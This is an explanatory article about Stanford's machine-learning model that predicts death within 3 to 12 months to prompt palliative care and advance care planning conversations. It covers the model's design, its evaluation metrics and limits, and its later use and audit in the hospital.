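# Stanford's deep learning project for palliative care and the lessons Nigam Shah drew from it

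## The clinical problem and how the project began

In 2017 and 2018, a group of doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University built a model that uses a patient's medical records to estimate their chance of dying within the next 3 to 12 months. They wanted palliative care staff to reach these patients while there was still time to ask what they wanted. Stanford Hospital later used models of this kind to prompt such conversations. Nigam Shah, the informatics researcher who conceived the project with the palliative care doctor Stephanie Harman, concluded more generally from the work that a model can predict very well and still do patients little good.

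### Palliative care and advance care planning

Palliative care aims to relieve seriously ill patients' symptoms and support their wishes, whether or not they are also receiving treatment meant to cure them. *Safeguarding palliative and serious illness care in America* (Rosa, Piscitello and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual specialist team as doctors, nurses, social workers and chaplains, sometimes with a pharmacist.

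Many people confuse palliative care with hospice. In the United States, hospice is a benefit under Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, and it requires a prognosis of six months or less. Patients must generally also give up treatment aimed at a cure, as KFF Health News' *What Is Palliative Care?* explains. Palliative care has neither requirement. NIH News in Health (2023) says it is never too early for people with a serious illness to start, and a patient having a bone marrow transplant in the hope of recovery can receive it too. So a model that predicts death will identify only some of the people palliative care is for.

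Advance care planning (ACP) means finding out and recording what a patient wants from care before the patient is too ill to say. It may produce a legal document called an advance directive. The National Cancer Institute's *Advance Directives* lists two types: a living will, which states which treatments a person would accept (such as a ventilator or tube feeding), and a durable power of attorney for health care, which names someone to decide for the person. For decades, American practice treated completing the document as all that ACP required. *What Clinicians and Researchers Should Know About the Evolving Field* (McMahan, Hickman and Sudore, 2024) traces the shift from that view towards a continuing conversation that also prepares the relatives who may have to decide.

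They illustrate the difference with a 75-year-old woman with metastatic cancer who suddenly cannot breathe. In one version, nobody has talked to her about her wishes. The hospital doctor finds only a five-year-old note from a knee operation saying that staff should try to resuscitate her, and her daughter tells staff to do everything. The woman dies after a week in intensive care, in pain and delirious. In the other version, a social worker has recorded that the woman's sister should make decisions for her and that the woman does not want to end up on machines. Staff keep her comfortable and call in her family.

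McMahan and colleagues report that a 2018 review of 80 earlier reviews found mixed evidence for ACP. A 2021 review restricted to better trials was largely positive, most clearly for relatives, who had less anxiety, depression and complicated grief. But those trials rarely showed that patients' care matched their wishes more closely. The authors argue that this is partly because researchers measured the match badly. The effect of ACP conversations on later care therefore remains uncertain.

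### The size of the gap

*Improving palliative care with deep learning* (Avati, Jung and colleagues, 2018), the main paper on the Stanford model, begins by stating that about 80% of Americans would like to spend their last days at home, but about 20% do. The 20% figure was already out of date. An article from the Association of American Medical Colleges cites an analysis in which 30.7% of deaths in 2017 happened at home and 29.8% in hospitals. For 2024, Trilliant Health's *More Americans Are Dying at Home but Hospital-Based Deaths Remain Most Common* (2026) puts the shares at 34.3% at home and 34.6% in hospitals. The 80% figure may also be a little high, since the Lown Institute's *Patients Want To Die At Home* reports a poll that found seven in ten. These figures still leave a gap of roughly 35 to 50 percentage points. However, place of death is a rough guide to whether anyone respected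 patients' wishes, because some patients are better off elsewhere and some change their minds.

Avati and colleagues cite a national registry estimate that 7 to 8% of hospital admissions need palliative care and that fewer than half of those patients receive it. Shah's 2017 slides, *Improving Palliative Care Using Patient Level Prediction*, put the share of admissions that receive it at 3.4%. Shah also counted 131,006 patients in Stanford's records who had died. Of these, 4,657 had a billing code for palliative care, and only 105 had one at least six months before death. These counts probably understate the care patients received, because some care was never coded and the records go back to 1990. Still, many codes would have to be missing for palliative care to have been common six months before death.

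Estimates of how many patients need palliative care vary a good deal with the question asked. On a single day in April 2021, staff in 48 Dutch hospitals considered whether they would be surprised if each patient died within 12 months (van der Velden, de Heij and colleagues, 2026, *Identification of Dutch hospital inpatients with possible palliative care needs*). Doctors said they would not be surprised for 35% of patients, several times the American estimate of 7 to 8% who need palliative care. A specialist palliative team was involved with only 6% of the patients in this 35%, yet the doctors thought a referral would be useful for only another 6%. This is partly because Dutch hospitals expect ordinary ward staff to provide most palliative care. The comparison suggests that the American figure is best read as a rough estimate of demand for specialists, and that many more patients might benefit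 from a simple talk about their wishes.

### Optimistic doctors and too few specialists

Avati and colleagues gave two reasons for the gap. Doctors tend to be overoptimistic and pressed for time, so they fail to refer patients who would benefit. Palliative care teams also have too few staff to find those patients by reading the chart of everyone admitted.

The best-known evidence for the first cause comes from Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*. They followed patients entering five hospice programmes in Chicago over 130 days in 1996. As each patient arrived, they telephoned the referring doctor and asked for a best estimate of how long the patient would live. The analysis covers 343 doctors and 468 patients. Christakis and Lamont counted a prediction as accurate if the patient's actual survival was within a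 third of it. By that standard, 20% of predictions were accurate, 63% were too optimistic and 17% were too pessimistic. On average, the doctors overestimated survival by a factor of 5.3. Even when the researchers accepted any survival between half and twice the prediction, only 34% of predictions were accurate.

The factor of 5.3 is an average of ratios, which a few patients who die within days can raise considerably. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) lists the same study with a median prediction of 77 days and a median survival of 24, a factor of about three. Doctors had also already recognised that the patients in the study were dying and sent them to hospice, whereas the Stanford team was looking for people months from death whom nobody had referred. Christakis and Lamont found smaller errors for patients who lived longer,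 so their figures do not apply directly to the people the Stanford team was looking for.

The evidence is stronger for the direction of the error than for its size. In the studies that White and colleagues gathered, overestimates outnumbered underestimates thirteen to five, with wide variation between studies. Doctors also do better when asked for a less precise estimate. *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, an analysis of 1,833 patients with incurable cancer, found that doctors and nurses who agreed on a joint answer of "days", "weeks" or "months or more" were right 61.9% of the time.

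It is less clear why doctors err. Christakis and Lamont found that doctors who had known a patient longer made more mistakes. In UChicago Medicine's *Doctors overestimate survival times for terminal patients* (2000), Christakis said that physicians do not want to believe that a patient they know well will do poorly. This is plausible, but the study's own example suggests the opposite, since each extra year of acquaintance raised the odds of an overly pessimistic prediction by 12%.

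Most large American hospitals have a palliative care team. The share of hospitals with 50 or more beds that reported one rose from 53% in 2008 to 67% in 2015, and *Palliative Care In U.S. Hospitals* (2026), from the Center to Advance Palliative Care (CAPC), puts it at 80.1% for 2024. But a hospital's team may see few of its patients. In its survey for 2014, CAPC (2016) found that the best-staffed teams saw 6.5% of all admissions and the smallest saw 2.9%. The specialty was still short of staff ten years later. CAPC's *America's Readiness to Meet the Needs of People with Serious Illness* (2024) counts 2.86 palliative care prescribers (doctors, advanced practice nurses and physician associates) for every 100,000 Americans, far too few to meet estimated demand.

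Stanford Medicine magazine's *Compassionate intelligence* describes one of Harman's patients, a 79-year-old man with pneumonia, heart disease, diabetes and emphysema who had no advance directive. He wanted to spend his last days with his wife, but she had recently had a stroke and he doubted that she could look after him. Harman, a social worker and the primary care team spent hours finding a home hospice service that would suit him. A team that spends hours on one patient cannot also read every chart in the hospital, so it waits for referrals from the doctors whose optimism is also part of the problem.

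### Why existing scores did not help

Avati and colleagues reviewed the tools doctors had developed over decades to make prognosis more objective. The scores that palliative specialists use, such as the Palliative Performance Scale, rate things like how well a patient walks, eats and stays alert. Someone has to examine the patient to produce these scores, and they were designed for people already in palliative care. Intensive care units have their own scores, such as the commonly used APACHE II, but these predict death in the hospital, and the prediction often comes too late for a real discussion of goals.

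A third group of tools is designed for early identification. CARING and PREDICT each use six criteria to find patients at risk of dying within about a year, and PREDICT is based on data from 976 patients. Other tools cover only patients with heart failure, patients with cancer or people over 65. The Stanford team objected that every tool they reviewed used too little data, too few variables or too simple a model, or covered only some kinds of patient. *Predicting life expectancy with a long short-term memory recurrent neural network* notes that, in practice, hardly anyone uses the available tools for identifying palliative patients, because they take too much time.

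In one earlier project, researchers asked the treating doctor at discharge whether the patient had palliative care needs, and trained a six-factor score to predict the answer. This method predicts need directly, but it relies on the judgement of treating doctors, who the Stanford team thought were overlooking patients who needed palliative care. Avati and colleagues considered need too hard to define precisely, so they predicted death as a proxy target, a measurable outcome that stands in for the one that matters.

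### How the project began

Shah trained as a doctor in India, then took a PhD in the United States and turned to analyzing biological and medical data. According to Stanford Medicine magazine, the idea of predicting mortality came while Shah was working with an advanced-illness group at a hospital near Stanford. A literature search confirmed the suspicion that doctors are poor at estimating how long terminally ill patients will live. The existing scorecards seemed inadequate, since Shah wanted a probability of death for every patient in the hospital, every day, without anyone filling in a form. The electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital file on each patient, already contained the data to calculate it from.

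In early 2017 Shah, then an associate professor of biomedical informatics, went to a hospital quality meeting, described an algorithm that predicts how likely a patient is to die within 12 months, and asked whether it would be useful. Harman said yes, adding that "physicians are terrible at predicting death." Harman hoped the model would find "patients who are sicker than we realize" and give staff an excuse to bring up advance care planning.

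The model that the magazine calls Shah's algorithm was the work of several people, according to the paper's contribution statement. Harman and Shah "envisaged the project", and Anand Avati, of the computer science department, and Kenneth Jung, of the department of medicine, built the model and wrote the code. Shah guided them with Lance Downing, also of the department of medicine, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng. The model, a deep neural network, was on the programme of a bioinformatics conference in Kansas City in November 2017. In the pilot that followed, Harman received a list of patients by email each morning. Shah's slides list the hospital's vice president of analytics and its chief medical information officer among the pilot's participants, and also list seed money from the department and from Stanford's data science institute.

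Shah said "I'd bet on my model over a physician any day" at predicting death 3 to 12 months ahead, but the 2018 paper does not test the model against doctors.

### How to measure such a model

A mortality model gives each patient a probability of dying within a set period. Staff then choose a threshold, and the computer flags every patient whose probability is above it. In an invented example, 100 patients enter a hospital and 10 of them will die within a year. The table shows what a model might do at three thresholds.

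| Threshold | Patients flagged | Flagged patients who die | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| 50% | 8 | 6 | 75% | 60% |
| 20% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 90% |

Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, or 6 of 8 at the middle threshold. Recall is the share of dying patients whom the model flags, or 6 of 10. Lowering the threshold flags more of the patients who will die, but also more who will live. In the cancer study above, doctors predicted death within a week with decent precision (77% of those predictions were right) but poor recall (they predicted only 37% of the deaths that came that soon).

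Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is nearly useless here. A model that labeled all 100 patients safe would be 90% accurate while missing all 10 who were not.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a model ranks patients by risk across all thresholds. Pairing each of the 10 patients who die with each of the 90 who live makes 900 pairs. If, in 810 of those pairs, the model gives the higher risk to the patient who dies, the AUROC is 0.90. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. Avati and colleagues report the AUROC but chose their model on precision and recall, because following up a flag takes staff time and precision indicates how often the follow-up is likely to be worthwhile.

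Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match the rates at which outcomes occur. In the invented example, 12 patients have scores between 20% and 50%, and 3 of them die. If their predicted risks average 25%, the model is well calibrated in that range. If every probability were halved, the order of the patients and the AUROC would stay the same, but the model would be poorly calibrated, and a 50% threshold would flag only patients whose original score was 100%.

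All of these measures count a flagged patient as a correct prediction only if the patient died within the period. A flagged patient with advanced cancer who lives for 14 months counts as a mistake, even if a palliative care doctor would have been glad to see that patient on the list.

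## How the 2018 model was built and tested

Avati and colleagues first presented the model in a 2017 conference paper, which won the best student paper award, according to the Stanford ML Group's project page. Their 2018 journal paper describes the same network and gives the same scores.

### The question the model answers

The team defined their proxy target as whether a patient would die within 12 months of a given date, and the network predicted this from the patient's records for the year before that date. For training, they used only deaths at least three months after the date, because palliative care takes time to arrange and Avati and colleagues considered a referral in the last three months generally too late. They stopped at 12 months because later deaths are harder to predict and because scarce palliative care staff should first see patients with more immediate needs.

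### Choosing a date for each patient

A hospital record can span decades, so the team had to pick one day in it as the prediction date. The model could use everything before that day as input, and what happened afterwards determined the correct answer.

For a patient who had died, the date had to fall on a recorded encounter with the hospital, 3 to 12 months before death. It also had to be at least 12 months after the patient's first encounter, so that there was a year of history. If several dates qualified, the team preferred hospital admissions, because staff can more easily start a conversation with a patient who is already in the hospital. They took the earliest of those admissions.

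Suppose a long-standing patient dies on 1 December. That year she visited a clinic in January, entered the hospital in April and July, and returned to the clinic in October. The October visit is too close to her death to use. The team would prefer a hospital admission to the January clinic visit, and would choose April because it is the earlier admission. They would then move the date to the second day of that admission, since the first tests and diagnoses usually reach the record within 24 hours.

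For patients with no recorded death, the team chose a date at least 12 months after their first encounter and at least 12 months before their last, so that each patient was known to be alive a year later. The team again preferred admissions, but this time took the latest date that qualified.

These rules excluded most of the patients in the database, which held records of 2,011,105 adults and children treated at Stanford's two hospitals up to 2014 (starting in 1990 according to the journal paper, 1995 according to the conference paper). The team found a suitable prediction date for 221,284 of them, of whom 15,713, or 7%, had died. The rules also excluded 88% of the recorded deaths. Only 10,779 patients had a prediction date during a hospital stay, and 1,131 of those died.

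The team randomly split the selected patients in a ratio of about 8:1:1. They trained the network on 177,011 patients, used another 22,139 to choose between versions of it, and kept the remaining 22,134 for the final test.

### From a medical record to a probability

The inputs are mostly counts of codes. American hospitals attach standard codes to diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions, largely for billing, and the team also counted types of encounter, such as outpatient visits. They divided the year before the prediction date into four slices:

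| Slice | Days before the prediction date | Length in days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 to 90 | 60 |
| 3 | 90 to 180 | 90 |
| 4 | 180 to 365 | 185 |

Each code gets a separate count in each slice. If doctors entered a code for rectal cancer twice last month and once five months ago, the count is 2 in slice 1, 1 in slice 3 and 0 in the others. The recent slices are shorter to give recent events more weight. The team added age, gender, race and ethnicity, along with summary statistics such as the largest number of codes entered in a day. After they dropped every feature that occurred in 100 patients or fewer, 13,654 remained. On average, a patient had nonzero values for 74 of them.

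The list includes no blood results, vital signs or text from doctors' notes. The network's input shows that a doctor ordered a scan, but not the result.

The network itself has 18 hidden layers of 512 units. Each unit in the first layer multiplies all 13,654 inputs by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function called SeLU. This function scales positive sums slightly and flattens negative ones, which helps to keep the numbers in a workable range across many layers. Each later layer does the same with the outputs of the layer before. A last unit produces a single number, *z*, and the logistic function turns it into a probability between 0 and 1:

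*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

During training, the penalty for each patient (the log loss) was −ln *p* if the patient died and −ln(1 − *p*) if the patient lived, where *p* is the model's predicted probability of death. For a patient who died, the penalty was about 0.1 if the model had predicted a 90% risk and 4.6 if it had predicted a 1% risk. After every batch of 128 patients, a standard algorithm called Adam adjusted the model's weights to reduce the penalty.

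A network of this size has about 11.5 million weights, and the training data contained 12,587 deaths. It could easily fit the peculiarities of the training patients and do badly on new ones. To guard against this, the team saved a copy every 250 batches and kept the one that did best on the validation patients. They tried networks of 2 to 32 layers and chose 18.

However, they report no simpler model trained on the same data, so the paper doesn't show whether deep learning was necessary. Blanes-Selva, Ruiz-García and colleagues (2019), in *Design of one-year mortality forecast at hospital admission based*, give some reason to doubt it. Using 36 features from a hospital in Valencia, they reached an AUROC of 0.911 with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and 0.885 with a neural network. They point out that 0.911 is better than the Stanford model's figure for admitted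 patients, but acknowledge that the data and evaluations differ. In particular, they counted deaths in the first three months, which are probably easier to predict. Stanford later used a gradient boosted model.

### The scores

| Measure | All test patients | Admitted patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Average precision | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Recall at 90% precision | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Brier score | 0.042 | not reported |

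Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall. A model that ranked patients at random would score about 0.07, the share of patients who died, so 0.69 is a large improvement. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting death as 1 and survival as 0, so lower is better. A model that gave every test patient the same 7.3% risk would score 0.067. Avati and colleagues also found the model reasonably well calibrated, though slightly more patients died than it predicted among those with the highest predicted risks.

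Recall at 90% precision is the most useful of these figures for palliative care staff because it can be converted into numbers of patients. The test set contained 22,134 patients, of whom 1,606 died. At the threshold where 90% of flags are right, the model flags about 607 patients, including about 546 who died and 61 who lived. It misses the other 1,060 or so who died.

A model with an AUROC of 0.93 can still miss two thirds of the deaths. Most of the 20,528 survivors were probably easy to rank below the patients who died, and those easy comparisons raise the AUROC without helping to separate the sickest patients from each other. Whether a lower threshold would be worthwhile depends on what happens after the model flags a patient, which Jung, Kashyap and colleagues later analysed in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (2020).

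A threshold set for 90% precision is different from a threshold of 90% probability. If the probabilities are about right, patients above a 90% risk will die at an average rate higher than 90%, so a list of only those patients would be shorter and miss even more deaths.

The figures for admitted patients matter most because the team planned to approach these patients. The AUROC is lower for them, probably because nearly everyone in hospital is ill. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* shows a similar limit for a different Stanford model, which had an AUROC of 0.82 for death within a year among patients who all had cancer. The figures for admitted patients are also less certain, and Avati and colleagues give no confidence intervals. If the test set held a tenth of the admitted patients, it contained only about 113 deaths among them, and a recall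 of 32% could plausibly be anything from 23% to 41%.

### Explaining a prediction by deleting codes

A doctor can't tell from a probability alone how the model reached it. The team therefore deleted every occurrence of one code from a patient's record, ran the model again and measured how far the probability fell. They called this drop the code's influence. They repeated the process for every code and listed the five most influential in each category. To test age, they set it to zero, and to test gender, they switched it to the opposite sex.

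The researchers delete codes but never add them, because adding a brain cancer code to almost any record would raise the predicted risk without helping to explain the result for a patient who does not have brain cancer.

One of their two worked examples is a patient with a predicted risk of 90.9% who did not die within the year. These were some of the largest influences:

| Item deleted | Count | Influence |
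|---|---|---|
| Scan encounters | 19 | 0.2239 |
| Cancer that had spread to the liver | 16 | 0.1299 |
| Rectal cancer | 3 | 0.1254 |
| Darbepoetin alfa, an anaemia drug | 1 | 0.0619 |
| Imaging of the leg | 1 | 0.0502 |
| Loratadine, an allergy drug | 1 | 0.0247 |

The journal paper defines influence as the drop in the logarithm of the probability, and the conference paper defines it as the drop in the probability, but both report the same numbers. Deleting the scans would lower this patient's risk from 91% to about 73% under the journal paper's definition, or to about 69% under the conference paper's.

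This patient counted as a false positive despite having rectal cancer that had spread to the liver. Avati and colleagues noted that high-scoring false positives often had a terminal diagnosis or used a lot of health care.

The method works less well on the paper's other example, an 81-year-old with a history of bladder and prostate cancer who did die. The most influential code, for bladder cancer, had an influence of 0.0051, so deleting it would lower the patient's risk only from 94.6% to about 94.1%. Setting the patient's age to zero would make even less difference. No single code mattered much, probably because the record held so many signs of serious illness. Deleting codes one at a time cannot show the effect of a group of codes that carry the same information.

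The influence of scans raises a further problem, because doctors order scans when they suspect something. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, warn that tests and orders bring clinicians' suspicions into a model, and that deleting one input cannot establish how much those suspicions contributed. They cite research on about 42.9 million hospitalizations in which models given only administrative data and records of staff activity performed nearly as well as models given full records.

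Harman hoped to find patients who were sicker than their doctors realised. But if predicted risk is high partly because doctors have ordered a lot of scans, some flagged patients will have doctors who are already worried. The flag may still be useful, since a doctor can order 19 scans for a patient with cancer without mentioning palliative care.

An early error showed the risk of relying on codes. Stanford Medicine magazine reports that a patient was listed as near death because someone had ordered an MRI scan under an insurance code for a brain tumour. The doctor later wrote "No brain tumor" in the record. The published model does not use text from notes, so such a correction would not affect its predictions. Shah left the inputs unchanged, saying that "the algorithm needs to learn to handle such cases."

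A retrained network might learn that a single brain tumour code with no treatment afterwards is often a false alarm. But this would not help with a patient scanned yesterday, because treatment would not have started yet even if the tumour were real. Deleting codes might show a doctor that the brain tumour code caused the high score, but the doctor would still have to open the chart to find out that there was no tumour.

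### The review of 50 charts

The scores measure how well the model predicts death. To check whether it also found people who needed palliative care, the palliative care team read the charts of 50 test patients, chosen at random from those above the 90% precision threshold. They judged all 50 suitable for referral on their prediction date, including any who lived more than a year longer. Avati and colleagues took this to suggest that death was a reasonable proxy for needing palliative care.

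The result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. At 90% precision, about 45 of the 50 patients would have died within the year, so it is unsurprising that palliative care doctors thought them suitable. The real test of the proxy is the other five or so, too few to show that false alarms are nearly always suitable for referral.

The review also included no unflagged patients, so it cannot show how many people who needed palliative care the model missed, or whether the reviewers would have judged palliative care appropriate for most seriously ill patients, flagged or not. The paper does not mention any attempt to hide from the reviewers that the model had flagged all 50.

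A later study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, *Looking Beyond Mortality Prediction* (2024), included both of these checks. Twenty primary care doctors judged a mix of high-risk and low-risk patients without being told which were which. Of the 284 patients they could assess, they thought 179 should have a serious illness conversation, a structured talk about prognosis, goals and fears. The Boston tool, which also predicted death within a year, had flagged 123 of the 179 and missed 56. The doctors saw no current need for a conversation with 22 of the 145 patients the tool flagged.

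In Boston, most flags were sensible, but almost a third of the patients doctors wanted to talk to had no flag. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers picked roughly equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk patients, which underrepresents low-risk patients if they are the majority in ordinary practice. The numbers do not carry over to Stanford, because these were outpatients with chronic illnesses and the tool was different, but they do show that a review of flagged patients alone can miss others whom doctors would want to talk to.

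### Why scores on live admissions could differ

The team chose the prediction dates knowing whether each patient would die in two months, ten months or twenty years, which nobody knows when a patient enters the hospital. *Countdown Regression* (Avati, Duan and colleagues, 2018), a paper by four of the same researchers and a new co-author, cites the palliative care model as an example of an approach that "implicitly conditions on the future outcome" when selecting dates, and warns that scores obtained this way can be too optimistic. The journal paper on the model, published six months later, does not discuss this.

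Their warning relies on *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction* (Sherman, Gurm and colleagues, 2018), which tested the effect on 49,909 hospital admissions in Boston. Sherman's team trained a model to predict death in the hospital using data from 24 hours before each patient died or went home. The model had an AUROC of 0.963 when they tested it at that same point, but it did significantly worse when they tested it 12 hours after admission, a time that does not depend on how the stay ends. Patients about to go home look much healthier than patients about to die, so the 24-hour test was unrealistically easy. Stanford's dates were at least three months before death, so the distortion there is probably smaller.

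How far the Stanford scores would change on live admissions is a matter of inference, since the paper reports no such test. Some of the selection rules made the test easier than real use:

- Everyone who counted as a survivor had no recorded death at all. A patient who died 14 months after an admission could not appear as a survivor at that admission, yet such patients are the hardest to tell apart from those who die within 12 months. On a ward they would add false alarms.
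- Every patient had at least a year of history at Stanford. A patient who arrives for the first time with advanced cancer has few codes, and the model could mistake a short record for good health.
- The test patients came from the same years as the training patients, so the scores do not show what happens when treatments or coding habits change.

Other rules had the opposite effect. The team used the earliest suitable date for patients who died, so they tested the model relatively far from death, when prediction is harder. They also left out deaths within three months. On a ward, the model would probably flag many patients this close to death. Those flags would correctly predict death within a year, but would often come too late for the kind of referral the team had in mind.

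The mix of patients would be different too. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022) report in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* that 24% of patients in a group used to check Stanford's later model died within 12 months, compared with 10.5% of the admitted patients in the 2018 data. When more patients die, a larger share of flags tends to be right. Precision on live admissions could therefore be higher or lower than in the test. To find out, the team would have to score patients as they arrived and wait a year.

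Avati and colleagues report no patient outcomes. Their pilot with newly admitted patients was under way when the paper appeared, and they promised to collect "objective outcome data", such as how often patients had a palliative care consultation and how often staff recorded patients' goals for care.

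## How Stanford Hospital used the predictions, and what changed

### The morning email

In the first pilot, the computer scored patients overnight and emailed Harman a list of new admissions whose predicted risk of dying in the next 3 to 12 months was 90% or more. The email gave no names and no reasons, according to Stanford Medicine magazine, so Harman read each patient's record to decide whether palliative care might help. On a typical day she discussed two or three of the listed patients with the doctors treating them. She also told Shah's group which patients she had picked so they could monitor the model. The palliative care team continued to take referrals from doctors.

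Harman found the list helpful, but the magazine does not report how many consultations followed or give any comparison with patients who were not on the list.

### A flag for the whole team

The journalist Robbins (2020) reported that Stanford tested a different arrangement for a few months in the winter of 2019–20. In July 2020 the hospital introduced it for everyone admitted to general medicine. *Using AI to Empower Collaborative Team Workflows* (Li, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes the design and the first year and a half.

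The software recalculates every patient's risk once a day. If the risk is above 25%, a flag appears in a column labelled "Recommended for Advance Care Planning" on the patient list that doctors, nurses and therapists all use. The team chose this threshold because it would flag about a quarter of general medicine patients. When they checked it on 5,965 earlier admissions, 60% of the flagged patients had died within 12 months. Lu and colleagues report that the model flagged 23% of the patients in this group and that 24% of all the patients died, which implies that it flagged about 58% of those who died. The flag reaches many more dying patients than a 90% list would, but it also produces more false alarms. A false alarm does fairly little harm when it leads to a conversation about what a seriously ill person wants.

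Staff see only the flag, not the probability. Ron Li, a Stanford doctor who helped lead the rollout, told Robbins, "We don't think the probability is accurate enough", and doubted that clinicians could interpret the number properly. Li and colleagues add that they had not optimised the model for calibration, and that staff did not need an exact risk to agree on what to do next. But a patient at 26% looks the same as one at 95%, so a doctor with time for only one conversation can't use the flag to choose between them.

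Clicking the flag opens a shared form that follows the Serious Illness Conversation Guide from Ariadne Labs. Clinicians who use the guide are trained to ask the patient's permission first, to check how well the patient understands the illness, and not to fear long silences. Different people can fill in separate sections of the form. Only doctors discuss prognosis. Occupational therapists, who help patients manage everyday tasks, can ask which abilities matter most to the patient. At first the whole team was supposed to meet briefly before anyone began, but staff said they had no time. Li and colleagues dropped the meeting and let any trained team member start a section and then message the others.

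Occupational therapists had wanted to take part in these conversations before, but usually had not. In interviews before the rollout, non-physician staff often said they felt unable to act when they disagreed with the doctor about a patient's risk. The flag gave them a reason to start a conversation that did not depend on the doctor's opinion. One therapist said the conversation "gave me a good understanding of who the patient is as a human being."

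Staff almost never told patients that software had prompted the conversation. Samantha Wang, a Stanford hospital doctor, told Robbins that it would be "very, very devastating" for patients to hear that a computer had predicted they would die within a year. Her reason is humane, but patients can't question a prediction they don't know about.

The people involved in the project disagreed about such matters. Researchers interviewed 17 designers, clinicians, administrators and patients, and in 2023 published five points on which their values conflicted:

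- how the prediction should enter end-of-life care
- who should receive it
- how to weigh benefits against harms
- whether the designers have a duty of trust to patients and clinicians
- whether to protect early research from outside pressure, such as news coverage

The design team responded by looking at other ways to fit the tool into hospital work. They also made clear that they had evaluated the predictions only as a sign that a patient needed advance care planning, not for other decisions that might depend on a patient's chance of dying. They prioritized keeping the research out of the public eye until they had finished studying its effects.

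### Which model produced the flags

The model Stanford Hospital used was most likely gradient boosted trees, although published accounts seem to conflict. Jung and colleagues describe a gradient boosted model, while Li and colleagues cite the 2017 conference paper, which describes the neural network, as the source of their model. In their audit, Lu and colleagues identify the model behind the "Recommended for Advance Care Planning" column as gradient boosted trees, and report almost the same precision (61%) in the same number of earlier patients. The citation in the case study is probably meant to credit the original idea.

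So deep learning produced Harman's morning list, and boosted trees produced the flags. The audit is direct evidence only for August 2021 to March 2022, when its predictions were made, but the matching validation figures make it very likely that the same model had run since July 2020. The scores in the 2018 paper therefore do not describe the tool that most Stanford staff used.

The later model also uses different inputs. It has 13,189, which Lu and colleagues list as age, sex, and the laboratory tests and procedures that doctors had ordered in the past year. Unlike the 2018 network, it does not use race or ethnicity. Because it relies heavily on doctors' orders, it too may flag patients whose doctors are already worried.

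### Doctors often knew already

Between July 2020 and January 2022, the model flagged 2,627 of 11,881 hospital stays in general medicine, or 22%. Li and colleagues aimed for a completed, documented conversation in 10% of flagged stays. They set the target this low because the conversations take a long time and are seldom urgent, and the model flagged about 138 stays a month. Staff kept up the target rate, though it varied from month to month, and someone other than a doctor contributed to 42% of the conversations. A rate of exactly 10% would mean about 260 conversations over the whole period, or 14 a month.

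The true number is probably higher, because staff did not always record conversations correctly, but most flagged stays probably still ended without a conversation. Li and colleagues report no rate for similar patients before July 2020, so we can't tell from their figures how many of these conversations would have happened anyway.

Doctors commonly complained that the flag told them nothing they didn't already know. Li and colleagues agreed that doctors often knew a patient would benefit from ACP, but found that they had not got round to it. The researchers concluded that the system helped mainly by committing the whole team to a standard routine, with the model as a "dispassionate mediator" when colleagues disagreed about risk. Harman, by contrast, had originally hoped to find patients who were sicker than anyone realised.

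The audit offers a rough check on the doctors' complaint. Lu and colleagues asked hospital doctors whether they would be surprised if each of their current patients died within a year. The doctors said they would not be surprised for 68 of the 85 flagged patients. The other 17 flags, or one in five, could have alerted a doctor to an unsuspected risk. The real share may be larger, since the doctors could see the flags when they answered. They also said they would not be surprised if 31 patients whom the model had not flagged died within a year.

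The coordination explanation is plausible, but it rests on interviews and feedback. The hospital introduced the flag together with training, a new form and permission for therapists to begin. It could have made the same changes without a mortality model, choosing patients by a simpler rule such as age plus a serious diagnosis. Li and colleagues did not test that alternative.

### What the audit found

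Lu and colleagues also asked whether Stanford needed its own model. Epic, which supplies the hospital's record software, sells an End-of-Life Index that uses only 46 inputs. The table compares the two models in general medicine. A flag counts as correct when the doctor would not have been surprised if the patient died.

| Measure | Stanford model | Epic index |
|---|---|---|
| Patients assessed | 225 | 305 |
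| Share flagged | 38% | 11% |
| Precision | 80% | 76% |
| Recall | 69% | 20% |

The Stanford model found far more of the patients whom doctors considered at risk than Epic's index did, with similar precision. Part of its lead comes from the thresholds, since Epic's index flagged only patients who scored above 45%. The comparison also favours Stanford's model because doctors could see its flags but not Epic's. The researchers excluded 45% of the doctors' usable answers from the analysis of Stanford's model because they could not match those answers to a prediction and the patient's demographic details.

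The researchers found no difference in performance between men and women. Among Hispanic or Latino patients whose race the hospital had recorded as "Other", doctors agreed with only 2 of 7 flags. This result is worrying, but the group is very small, and Lu and colleagues warn that the hospital's records of race and ethnicity are unreliable.

The audit covered general medicine, cancer wards and primary care. It took an average of 115 hours of work per setting, spread over 8 to 10 months, and data analysis took 48 of those hours. In the two settings where the researchers gave doctors chocolates for answering, organising the chocolates took about 24 hours, roughly three times as long as the doctors spent answering.

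### Conversations and patient benefit at Stanford

A recorded conversation shows that staff asked a patient about their wishes, but not whether the patient's later care followed those wishes. Li and colleagues also planned to measure referrals to hospice and palliative specialists, readmissions, and changes in resuscitation instructions.

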